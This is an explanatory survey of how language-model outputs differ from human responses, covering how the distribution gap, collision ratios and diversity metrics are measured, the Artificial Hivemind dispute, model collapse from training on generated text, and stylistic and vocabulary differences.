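# The gap between language model responses and human responses, and what happens when models are trained on their own text

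## Language models, their responses and training on generated text

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. A person gives it a prompt, such as a question or the opening of a story, and the program returns a response. Individual responses from current models usually read well. In bulk, they differ from what people would write for the same prompts, and they resemble one another more than human responses do. Developers still train new models on such text, sometimes including text from the model they are training, and model-generated web pages end up in later training sets. Whether this does harm depends on how much model responses differ from human ones and on how repeated training changes that difference.

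### From tokens to a response

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are frequent strings of characters. Most common words are a single token, and rarer words take several. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the string "abcababc". Replacing "ab" with "d" gives "dcddc", and then replacing "dc" with "e" gives "ede". For English, the final vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more.

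Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response y₁…yₙ to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

To produce a response, software draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities and appends it to the text. The model then computes the probabilities for the next position, and the process repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end. The same prompt can therefore yield a different response each time, and the response a user sees is one sample from a distribution over all possible responses.

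Two settings reshape the probabilities before each draw. Temperature, T, raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest. Take an invented model with five candidate tokens after "Name a tree":

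| Next token | Model's own probability | At temperature 0.5 | With top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| oak | 50% | 72.4% | 54.3% |
| maple | 25% | 18.1% | 27.2% |
| pine | 17% | 8.4% | 18.5% |
| birch | 6% | 1.0% | 0% |
| yew | 2% | 0.1% | 0% |

At temperature 0.5 yew falls from one draw in 50 to roughly one in 860. With top-p at 0.9 it never appears.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, proposed top-p after finding problems with text generated by GPT-2, a model of that year. Sampling from the full distribution produced incoherent text, because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together held too much probability. Searching for the most probable text produced endless loops. Truncation fixed much of this for GPT-2, and adjusting the distribution remained common practice. However, the setting a user requests is not always applied.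 In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) requested temperature 0 from 105 models through a commercial service, and 47 of them kept varying their responses as before. Anyone who generates a training set this way should check that the requested settings took effect.

### What training aims at

Developers first pretrain a language model by adjusting its parameters to predict each next token in a very large text corpus as well as possible. The penalty for each token is its cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token.

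Suppose the corpus contains the tree prompt many times, followed by oak half the time, maple a quarter of the time, and so on down the second column of the table. A model with exactly those probabilities has the lowest possible average loss, which is 1.24 using natural logarithms. A model with the sharper probabilities in the temperature column has an average loss of 1.42, because its loss is slightly lower on each oak but much higher on each birch and yew.

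The difference between the two losses, 0.18, is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

The divergence is the average, over text drawn from p, of the logarithm of the ratio between the text's probability under p and its probability under q. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, and swapping p and q generally changes it. Cross-entropy loss equals this divergence plus a constant that depends only on the corpus, so reducing the loss reduces the divergence, and the ideal solution is the distribution of the training text itself. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) sets out this result and the reasons real models miss the ideal: imperfect optimisation, finite data, and limits on what the network can express.

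An ideal pretrained model, sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, would show all the variety of its corpus. That variety still differs somewhat from that of people, because developers filter the web text and remove duplicates before training. Baptista and colleagues note that this processing shifts the distribution.

A model that has had only this training is a base model. It continues the text it is given rather than answering it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with an internet gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops.

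That further training is post-training, and it has three main tools:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues next-token training on chosen prompts and target responses, which raises the probability of those responses and of others like them.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, and raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one.
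- Reinforcement learning has the model generate responses, scores them with a reward, and raises the probability of whatever scores well, usually with a KL penalty for straying far from the starting model.

SFT still trains a model to reproduce a distribution, now that of the target responses, whether people or models wrote them. DPO and reinforcement learning drop this goal. If one response scores best, the reward itself does not penalize the model for giving that response nearly all the probability. In a simple illustration, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) drew random integers from 0 to 10 from Llama 3.1's base model and four post-trained versions of it. The base model came closest to a uniform spread, while the post-trained versions tended to overproduce 7, as people do.

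### The distribution gap

For a given prompt, people give each possible response with some probability, and a model gives it with some other probability. The distribution gap is the difference between these two sets of probabilities.

The gap between models and people is easy to see in one-word responses. Parikh gave the 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and compared the responses in 20 of the categories with older psychological norms, in which people listed members of a category. When asked for a tree, the models said oak 95% of the time, while oak made up 31% of people's first responses.

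A set of model responses can differ clearly from a set of human ones even when no individual response has anything wrong with it. A single "oak" is a normal human response, and is only about three times as likely to come from the pool of models as from a person. But ten independent responses would all be "oak" about eight times in a million at the human rate, and about 60% of the time at the models' rate. On average, a thousand responses would include about 310 oaks if they came from people and 950 if they came from models.

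It takes more responses to notice that a model rarely gives a common answer than to notice that it repeats one. Orange is 14% of people's first responses when asked for a fruit, but only 3 of 828 model responses. In a group of ten people, there is a 22% chance that nobody says orange, so its absence from ten model responses proves little. If a model said orange as often as people do, orange would be missing from fifty responses only about once in 1,900 times. Participants interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (2026) routinely sampled five to ten outputs to get a sense of a distribution, which is too few to reliably reveal such a gap, and they found even those hard to compare by eye.

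KL divergence depends on both kinds of difference, but its direction determines which contributes more. If all trees other than oak are counted as one response, KL(people ‖ models) is 1.46, mostly because people often give responses that models rarely do. KL(models ‖ people) is 0.93, mainly because models answer "oak" more often than people do.

The tree figures need careful interpretation because they pool many models, the human participants were US undergraduates around 2004, and listing members of a category is a different task from answering with one word. A gap between models and people is also not always a fault. When asked for a country, 66% of those students named the United States, while the models named it in two of 820 responses. Few users outside the US would want the models to match the students on this question.

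The same concentration appears in tasks where the correct distribution is known in advance, so no comparison with human responses is needed. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked to pick a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100 returned 42 in 78% of 200 calls. When the prompt ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls.

Studies of longer text often have no human responses for comparison. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and found a river in 80.5% of them. The models' metaphors are clearly repetitive, but nobody has measured how often people would use a river in a matched experiment, so the size of the gap is unknown. The paper raises the same objection to *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang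 and colleagues reported heavy repetition within and across models without collecting human responses.

### How generated text becomes training data

The simplest route is to copy a stronger model. Developers collect its responses and use them as SFT targets, or train the new model to match its probabilities for every candidate token. Both methods are called distillation, and the model that supplies the targets is the source model. Commercial products use distillation too. Parikh gives the example of DeepSeek's v3-0324, a chat model whose main change was training on the outputs of another DeepSeek model built for reasoning.

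In self-distillation, the source is the model itself or an earlier version of it. This would be circular if nothing were added. In a common method described by Lambert, the addition is a hint or a correct demonstration in the prompt. The model computes its token probabilities once with this addition and once without it, and training pulls the second set towards the first. The company Cursor used a variant with short textual hints about bugs for its Composer 2.5 coding model.

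Selection is another way to add information. In rejection sampling, developers generate several responses per prompt, score them with a reward model, and fine-tune on the best. Reinforcement learning is another example, since it requires sampling from the model during training.

Developers also have models rewrite existing pretraining text. The content then comes from people and the wording from a model, so the text is hard to classify as either human-written or model-generated. Lambert counts it as synthetic data.

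In all these cases the developer knows, or could record, which model wrote the text, from which prompt and at which settings. Model-written text on the web comes without this information. The next crawl collects it along with human-written pages, and it is usually unlabelled.

Any of these routes can repeat, and then they form a loop:

human text → model 0 → generated text → training set 1 → model 1 → generated text → training set 2 → model 2 → …

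One cycle of generating text and training the next model on it is a round. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training mixture at round t as

Dₜ = (1 − λₜ) D₀ + λₜ pₜ

where D₀ is the distribution of human text, pₜ that of the current model's output, and λₜ the share of generated text. If new generated text replaces everything before it, λ is 1 and the human text is gone after the first round. In the other common design, accumulation, developers add new generated text to all the earlier data. With equal amounts per round the human share then falls to a half, a third, a quarter, and keeps shrinking without reaching zero.

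Sampling settings also affect the models trained on the generated text. In the tree example, text generated with top-p at 0.9 contains no birch and no yew. If this text replaces the earlier training data, a next model that learned it perfectly would never name either tree. Xie and Hu warn that low temperature and tight truncation remove rare content from the next training set.

### Diversity collapse and model collapse

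Diversity collapse is a loss of variety among a model's responses to one prompt, whatever the cause. Ordinary post-training on human-written targets and human preferences could produce it in a single pass, without repeated training on the model's own text.

Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and later of quality, over rounds of training on generated text. The term dates from 2023, when Shumailov and colleagues trained small models on their own output. This repeated training may cause diversity collapse, and a source model that already lacks variety supplies less varied text for the first round, but evidence of model collapse is not evidence of diversity collapse, or vice versa.

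In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. Three concern the loss on real data: a catastrophic rise (how large often goes unstated), any rise at all, and a rise without limit as rounds go on. Four concern the shape of the distribution: its variance shrinks to nothing, whole clusters of content vanish or blur together, rare content disappears, or the model starts to produce content that the real data never contained. The last is a change in scaling law, meaning that extra training data no longer improves the model at the expected rate.

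Whether a result counts as collapse depends on the definition chosen. In one experiment on an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen. Another group concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, since the error had stopped rising.

The list of eight definitions has since grown. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proposes that a model has collapsed if, as rounds and sample sizes grow, its parameters end up at least some fixed distance from the true ones with probability one. The paper argues that a developer runs a chain of training rounds only once, so an average over many hypothetical chains offers little guidance. *Context Collapse* (2026) also favors statements about what almost every individual chain does over statements about the average.

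## How to measure the gap between model and human responses

To test whether a model's responses are too alike, or whether the model has collapsed, researchers choose a fixed list of prompts, collect several human responses to each, sample the model several times under recorded settings, and then choose a measure and a baseline. Published studies differ at each of these steps, which causes some of their disagreements about models.

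### Collecting comparable responses

Measuring the gap requires more than one response per prompt. Suppose a model has memorised one human response to each prompt and always returns it. Its responses, pooled across prompts, would look just like human text, but repeating a prompt would always produce the same reply.

Human responses are harder to collect than model responses. For *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) themselves wrote eight responses to each of 100 prompts, such as a request for a riddle or for a capital city in Africa. They all worked or studied at one institution, so they treat the variety in their responses as a rough lower limit on the variety among people in general.

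In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) took stories from a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to each other's prompts. They kept 44 prompts with two pairs of stories each. The stories in a pair had to be posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither author was likely to have read the other's story first. Each story also had to be 200–300 words long and have at least 100 upvotes. These requirements make the stories more similar in length and quality, but they leave only stories that readers liked.

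People paid online for fresh responses may now submit text written by language models. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts but did not use it as a baseline, because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using only human text from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. However, models may have been trained on public text from that period, which could make their responses look more human than they would on new prompts.

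Sampling settings need the same care. Nieth and colleagues used temperature 1 and top-p 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. *Artificial Hivemind* used temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, which discards the least likely tokens and may cause some of the repetition it reports. Someone describing a model should leave its probabilities unchanged, but someone checking a training set should use the settings that will generate it.

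Small changes in the wording of a prompt seem to matter less. In a test in *Artificial Hivemind*, 42 models responded to 30 prompts and to four paraphrases of each. The average similarity was 0.82 between responses to the same wording and 0.78 between responses to different wordings, on a scale where 1 means identical.

### Counting matches

For short responses, it is enough to count how often two of them are the same. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, define the collision probability as the chance that two independent responses to a prompt match:

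C(p) = Σ p(y)²

The collision probability, C, is the chance that two responses to the same prompt match. If people give response y with probability p(y), their collision probability is the sum of p(y)² over all possible responses. The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by the human one. A ratio above 1 means that the model has too little variety, and a ratio below 1 means that it has more than people do. The effective number of responses, 1/C, is the number of equally likely responses that would match at the same rate.

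Take an invented prompt, "Name a colour", to which people and two models give only three responses:

| | People | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| blue | 30% | 15% | 50% |
| green | 20% | 5% | 30% |
| Collision probability | 0.38 | 0.665 | 0.38 |
| Collision ratio | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Effective number of responses | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| KL(people ‖ model) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

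Model 1 overproduces the most common human response, and its effective number of responses falls from 2.6 to 1.5. Model 2 has a perfect collision ratio, although it produces "red" less than half as often as people do. The ratio measures only variety, so a model can have a perfect ratio and still have a large distribution gap.

A small distribution gap, on the other hand, guarantees similar variety. Skobelev and colleagues prove that, for human probabilities p and model probabilities q,

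|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p ‖ q)

In the proof, the collision probability is the average, over random pairs of responses, of a score that is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. This average can differ between people and the model by at most the total variation distance between their distributions over pairs, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of pairs. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. Because the two responses in a pair are independent, the divergence for pairs is twice that for single responses, so the bound is the square root of the single-response divergence. For Model 1, the collision gap is 0.285, the total variation distance between the distributions over pairs is 0.39, and the bound is 0.50.

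SFT on human responses reduces the KL divergence in the bound, so a model that fits those responses closely enough must also match their variety. In the paper's experiments, enough fine-tuning on human survey answers brought the ratio close to 1.

The bound is of little use for long responses. The divergence adds up over tokens, and a collision gap can never exceed 1, so the bound gives no information once the total divergence reaches 1. A 300-token response reaches that total with an average divergence of only about 0.0033 per token.

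Estimates from small samples need a correction. If ten people answer red five times, blue three times and green twice, squaring the shares gives 0.38, but this counts each response as matching itself. Skobelev and colleagues count only pairs of different respondents:

Ĉ = Σ m(m − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

m is the number of people who gave a particular response, and n is the total number of people. The ten responses give 28/90, or 0.31. The estimate is also noisy. With eight people and the human shares in the table, its standard error is about 0.12, nearly a third of the true value. Fifty people would reduce the standard error to 0.04, and averaging over 100 similar prompts with eight people each would reduce it to about 0.01.

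Skobelev and colleagues computed the ratio for four small instruction-tuned models on three large opinion surveys, whose fixed answer options make matches easy to count. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked for that group's answer. Before any fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had median ratios between 0.99 and 1.10.

Complete programs almost never match exactly, so the comparison for coding problems used a similarity score between 0 and 1, based on the structure of the code. On this measure, the same four models had median ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, and both Qwen models produced more varied programs than people did. Mistakes may explain some of the extra variety, because the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the model programs only had to parse. Still, too little variety is not inevitable, and a sound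 measure has to be able to show too much variety as well as too little.

### Measures for longer text

The simplest measures for longer text count word sequences. Distinct-n is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of responses divided by the total number of n-word sequences. It takes little compute and helps expose stock phrases, but it counts two river metaphors as variety if their wording differs, and the score tends to fall as responses get longer. Zhang and colleagues tried BLEU and ROUGE, which also measure overlap in wording, and found that both diverged from human judgments of whether two responses differed in substance.

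An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers meant to capture its content, so texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists. It is 1 when the directions are the same and near 0 for unrelated texts. The most common measure of variety is the average distance between all pairs of responses.

The average distance between pairs of responses doesn't show how the responses are arranged. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) separate variety (how many categories the texts cover), balance (how evenly the texts are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are). They built collections of 10,000 items that differed in only one of these, and tested whether 21 embedding measures ranked the collections correctly. Several measures beat average pairwise distance on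 all three, and graph entropy did best overall. The real texts in this benchmark covered known Wikipedia topics, so the measures may perform differently on fifty responses to one prompt.

The Vendi score is a popular alternative to the average, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in *The Vendi Score* (2022). The calculation starts with a table of the similarities between all n responses. After division by n, the table has eigenvalues λ that sum to 1, and the score is

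exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The result is an effective number of different responses, from 1 if all are identical to n if no two have anything in common. If similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues are the shares of each response. In the colour example, people then score 2.8 and Model 1 scores 1.8. Both figures are higher than the collision-based ones because the entropy formula gives more weight to rare responses.

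This difference in weighting can change a ranking. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) compared the words that people and models used to complete sentences. Human responses had the highest entropy but only average Simpson concentration (another name for collision probability). People used a broad vocabulary but still shared some favourite words.

The Vendi score also depends on what goes into the similarity table. *Mind the Gap* (2025) used word sequences for one version of the score and embeddings for another, which separates variety of wording from variety of meaning. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) compares systems only under the same embedding model and computes the score separately for each prompt. Rankings may be more stable than scores. When *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) tried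 five embedding models on one set of outputs, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with those from the main embedding model. Human and model sets should be the same size, since a set of eight responses cannot score above eight.

All these measures give one number for people and another for the model, so they can miss differences in content, as they do with Model 2. Detecting such differences requires comparing the two sets of responses directly. Wasserstein distance is the smallest total movement that would turn one set into the other, where each movement counts as the share of responses moved times the distance they move. To turn Model 1's responses into people's, 15% of all responses must move from red to blue and 15% from red to green. If red lies 0.2 from blue and 0.6 from green, the Wasserstein distance is 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.12. Unlike KL divergence, Wasserstein distance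 depends on how similar the responses are, and it stays finite when the model never gives a response that some people give. However, with a few hundred responses and embeddings of several hundred dimensions, even two human samples can lie far apart.

MAUVE, which Pillutla and colleagues introduced in 2021, clusters the embeddings of model and human responses together and uses KL divergence to compare how the two sets are distributed across the clusters. It needs no matched prompts, but it misses differences within a cluster. Nieth and colleagues note that its results correlate well with human judgment, but object that the embeddings don't show which features of the text differ.

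Their own method counts 67 grammatical and lexical features in each text, then computes the maximum mean discrepancy between the human and model texts. This is the average similarity within the human set, plus the average within the model set, minus twice the average between the sets. To see how large a gap arises by chance, they repeatedly drew pairs of separate samples from the human corpus and measured the distance between them. All seven open-weight models differed from people by this test, in five kinds of writing, and the largest model was not always the closest to them. Each model text came from a different prompt, so the test cannot detect repeated responses to one prompt.

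Another direct test is to train a classifier to tell human responses from model ones. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is one half plus half the total variation distance between the two distributions. In the colour example, that is 65% for both Model 1 and Model 2. The classifier can do much better on Model 1 if it sees ten responses at a time. A rule that labels a set as the model's if it contains seven or more reds would be right about 85% of the time. On long text, though, a classifier can reach high accuracy by detecting a trivial formatting habit, and low accuracy may only mean that the classifier was weak.

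None of these methods measures whether a difference matters to a reader. Zhang and colleagues therefore labelled 1,100 pairs of responses by whether someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. It agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs. By the classifier's count, ten responses from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, contained 2.9 different ones on average, while ten from the tiny Llama 3.2 1B contained 6.7. This count includes bad responses, and when the researchers also scored quality, the small model fell behind GPT-4o.

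### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

The argument over *Artificial Hivemind* centres on its choice of baseline. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and computed the average cosine similarity between responses in each set of 50. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of the sets. Their baseline was the similarity between responses to different prompts, which is 0.1 to 0.2.

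Schaeffer and colleagues object that a joke about electric cars and an essay on Rome would differ whoever wrote them. They instead used the original responses to compare pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They identified these pairs by clustering the embeddings and, separately, by having a language model label the idea in each text. The pairs identified by clustering had a median similarity of 0.72, and 32% of them scored above 0.8. For the pairs identified by labels, the figures were 0.70 and 20%. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two responses share an idea.

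Accounting for this objection makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of all same-prompt pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even under min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. This stricter baseline also consists of model responses, so a style shared by all models could raise it. Style alone adds little similarity when the topics differ, since pairs of responses to different prompts scored 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models. Without human responses, we can't tell whether style adds more when the topic is the same.

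A second statistic in *Artificial Hivemind* has a similar problem. The 50 most similar responses to a prompt came from about 8 of the 25 models. The number would be 1 if the models shared no ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if it were impossible to tell which model wrote each response. Nobody knows what it would be for 25 people writing independently.

The two papers also disagree about the best-known example, metaphors about time. *Artificial Hivemind* originally reported that these formed "just two primary clusters", a river and a weaver. The current version, from October 2026, describes the weaver as secondary to the river. When Schaeffer and colleagues labelled 2,150 of the original responses, from 43 open-weight models, 90% used a river and 3% used weaving. Those were not the 25 models in the original figure, but the 750 metaphors already mentioned,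 from 15 other models, showed the same pattern, with a river in 80.5% and many rarer images in the rest. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested eleven other topics, which they had picked in advance. Time was the least varied of the twelve, measured by how similar each model's responses were to one another.

Even a count of ideas depends on what is included. In the 15-model set, the effective number of images was 6.2 when every image was counted, but 1.9 among the 617 of 750 responses that used only one metaphor. Another 132 responses offered several metaphors to choose from. The lower figure is more useful to a developer who wants to know what a user will read.

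People might favour the river too, since it is one of the oldest images of time. The University of Washington's Allen School (2026) suggested in its account of the original paper that ten people might write ten different metaphors, but neither study tested this.

Thennal D K and Hatzel gave human annotators a reference short story and two others written for the same prompt, and asked which of the two was closer to the reference in narrative. Two annotators judged each of 100 sets and agreed on 86% of them. When a model had written the reference, the annotators chose a different model's story over a human one 91% of the time. When a person had written the reference, they still chose the model's story over another person's in 73% of judgments, although there were only 11 such sets.

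The researchers then automated the comparison by having GPT-5 extract the themes, actions and outcomes of each story and comparing embeddings of the results. This method agreed with the annotators 82% of the time. Across ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, a human story was closer to another person's story than to a model's in only 31% of comparisons. If human stories resembled one another as much as they resembled the models' stories, the figure would be about 50%. The figure was 7% when GPT-5 itself was the judge and the researchers counted only the four strongest models and GPT-5's most confident verdicts. The direction of the result is well supported, but its size depends heavily on the method.

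### What a sound measurement would need

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that no measure of similarity in meaning has passed a proper test on the kinds of prompts, and at the scale, that current claims rest on. They propose collecting human judgments of similarity on matched sets of responses, checking which automatic measure agrees with them best, and using the judgments to set thresholds. Tevet and Berant ran a smaller test of this kind in 2021. Embedding similarity was the best automatic measure of variety in content, but it did worse than human raters, and worse still when differences in wording no longer signaled differences in content. Replacing the raters with a language model is doubtful, since language models tend to rate text higher when it resembles their own.

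Poor writing may also make a set of stories seem less varied to human raters than it is. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) offers this explanation for why raters saw a much larger difference in variety between two methods than an automatic score showed. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) found that a model judge, too, often rated low-quality responses as less diverse. Raters should therefore compare sets of similar quality. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), annotators confirmed that every set of research proposals was coherent and on topic, and the Vendi score then matched the majority's view of variety in 87% of cases.

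The human responses should come from the population whose writing the model is meant to match, and be written under conditions that rule out help from a model. A developer should collect enough of them to split in two, because the difference between the halves shows how large a difference chance alone produces. The developer should then report one measure of variety within each prompt, one direct comparison of content, and the share of the most common idea. With two hundred supervised writers, a developer could estimate the share of people who use the river metaphor to within about seven percentage points, which is precise enough to tell whether 80% is unusual.

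## How model responses differ from human ones

Most comparisons of model and human text collect one response per prompt, so they can detect habits that recur across prompts but not repetition among responses to the same prompt. The results are broadly consistent in showing that post-trained models write denser and more formal prose than people, understate how much people's opinions differ, and are too polite when they play a customer. The results conflict on whether models have a richer or poorer vocabulary than people, partly because the studies measure different things.

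### Grammar and style

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, started from 12,000 English texts in six genres, from academic articles to television scripts. They gave each of six models roughly the first 500 words of a text, asked for 500 more in the same style, and compared the result with what the human author wrote next. All six models produced usable continuations for 8,290 of the texts. The researchers counted 66 grammatical and lexical features, almost the same list that Nieth and colleagues used.

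GPT-4o and its smaller version differed most from people. These are four of the features that GPT-4o overused:

| Feature | Example | Rate relative to people | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Leaning on the rail, she waited" | 5.3 | 1.38 |
| Nominalization | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| Phrasal coordination | "calm and patient" | 1.9 | 0.81 |
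| "That" clause as subject | "That she waited surprised him" | 2.6 | 0.77 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, and by convention 0.8 is large. A classifier given only the feature counts misclassified 4.2% of the model texts as human. Larger models' texts were no closer to human ones than those of smaller models from the same family. Texts from Llama 3's base models, however, were much closer than those from the versions post-trained to follow instructions.

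*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) compared 16 models on a corpus of British English, and base models also did best there. It groups similar features into six dimensions, such as how narrative a text is. Human writing also shifts along these dimensions within a text, so the benchmark compares each model's average shift with the difference between the first and second parts of the human texts. By this standard, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B shifted about as much as the human authors did. Most other models moved towards informational prose and explicit reference, which means spelling out places and times instead of writing "here" or "later". They stayed close to the human texts on the narrative dimension.

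Temperature had no systematic effect on these dimensions, so raising it is unlikely to make the grammar of a training set more human. The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's prompt, mattered much more. GPT-3.5's style with ChatGPT's original long system prompt was closer to GPT-4's style than to its own style with a short system prompt.

The gap was larger in Czech, where the best model scored about as badly as the worst models did in English. The scores are only roughly comparable, because the Czech benchmark has eight dimensions of its own and both depend on corpus size.

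Newer models do not necessarily write more like people. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) compared the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles with paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines and first three words. Six were base models from 2023, and six, including GPT-4o, were newer instruction-tuned models with training data up to 2024. Each source supplied between 24,000 and 51,000 sentences. The journalists used the widest range of grammatical constructions, and the newer models used the narrowest. In the journalists' 2025 text, 32% of sentences had 15 tokens or fewer, compared with 35% to 39% for the base models and 1% to 4% for the newer models. The newer models also used fewer names, dates and measurements.

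This comparison can't separate the effect of a model's age from the effects of its post-training or prompt. The base models continued the text, while the newer models were told to write one paragraph of two or three sentences. The researchers also sampled at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.92, which reduces variety.

A model asked to continue human text gets a long sample of the style to match. Nieth and colleagues set a harder task by describing only the situation in their prompts, such as who was talking and about what. Each model wrote 600 texts in each of five registers (varieties of language suited to particular situations). Qwen models came closest to human writing in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus 70B came closest in academic introductions and how-to articles. Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little.

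All seven models overused participial clauses and nominalizations in every register, except for the Qwen models in stories. The features generally varied less among model texts than among human ones in four registers, but more in conversation. A developer who averages over registers could therefore miss both the low variation and the high variation.

Models also make human writing more formal when they edit it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a model contained 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than unaided essays. Even when the researchers requested minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. People revising their own essays typically changed each category by less than 5%.

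Checking whether a rewrite keeps the original's meaning is unlikely to catch changes in style. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), three models polished 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 research papers, and 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that models were making writing styles more alike while leaving the overall meaning unchanged, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). A developer who filters rewritten text only by its similarity to the original would keep most of it, even if its style had changed.

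### Vocabulary

Models use some words far more often than people do. In the texts that Reinhart and colleagues collected, GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The number of texts containing a word matters because a single text can produce a high ratio. One Llama base model used the name Deborah at 52 times the human rate, largely because one text repeated it 308 times.

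It is harder to say whether model vocabulary as a whole is richer or poorer. A common measure is the type-token ratio, which is distinct-n for single words (different words divided by total words), so it also tends to fall as a text gets longer. This may explain an apparent contradiction between two studies of academic writing:

- *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found a poorer vocabulary in peer reviews by 12 models, with ratios of 0.57 to 0.70 against 0.73 for human reviewers. The models' reviews averaged 194 to 516 words, and the human ones 155.
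- *LLM-REVal* (2025) found a richer vocabulary in model-written papers, with a ratio of 0.43 against 0.26 for human papers. Here the models' texts were the shorter ones.

Length does not explain every difference between model and human responses. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* (2026) used a measure that depends less on length. In one group of creative texts, the models scored 191 and people scored 97.

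In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a better explanation: model text can have a more varied vocabulary than human text within each document but a less varied one across a collection. They had Llama 3 8B rewrite eight collections of human documents, and added a ninth set in which people and ChatGPT had answered the same questions. Within documents, the model text had a higher type-token ratio (distinct words divided by total words), even in collections where the rewrites were about as long as the originals.

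The researchers ranked the words in each whole collection by frequency and analyzed the 2,000 most common separately. In eight of the nine sets, the models used these common words more evenly than people did. Among the less common words, frequency fell more steeply with rank in the model text than in the human text in all nine sets. In informal forum answers, for example, the fitted curves imply that the 20,000th most common word is 44 times rarer than the 2,000th in human text, and 71 times rarer in the rewrites. The pattern for rare words also held at three temperatures and for two other models.

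An unusual word like "tapestry" can add variety to each text that uses it while making the texts more like one another. For a training set, variety across the collection matters more than variety within each text, because repeated training tends to lose rare content first. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also found that people used a wider range of words and phrases across its corpora than models did.

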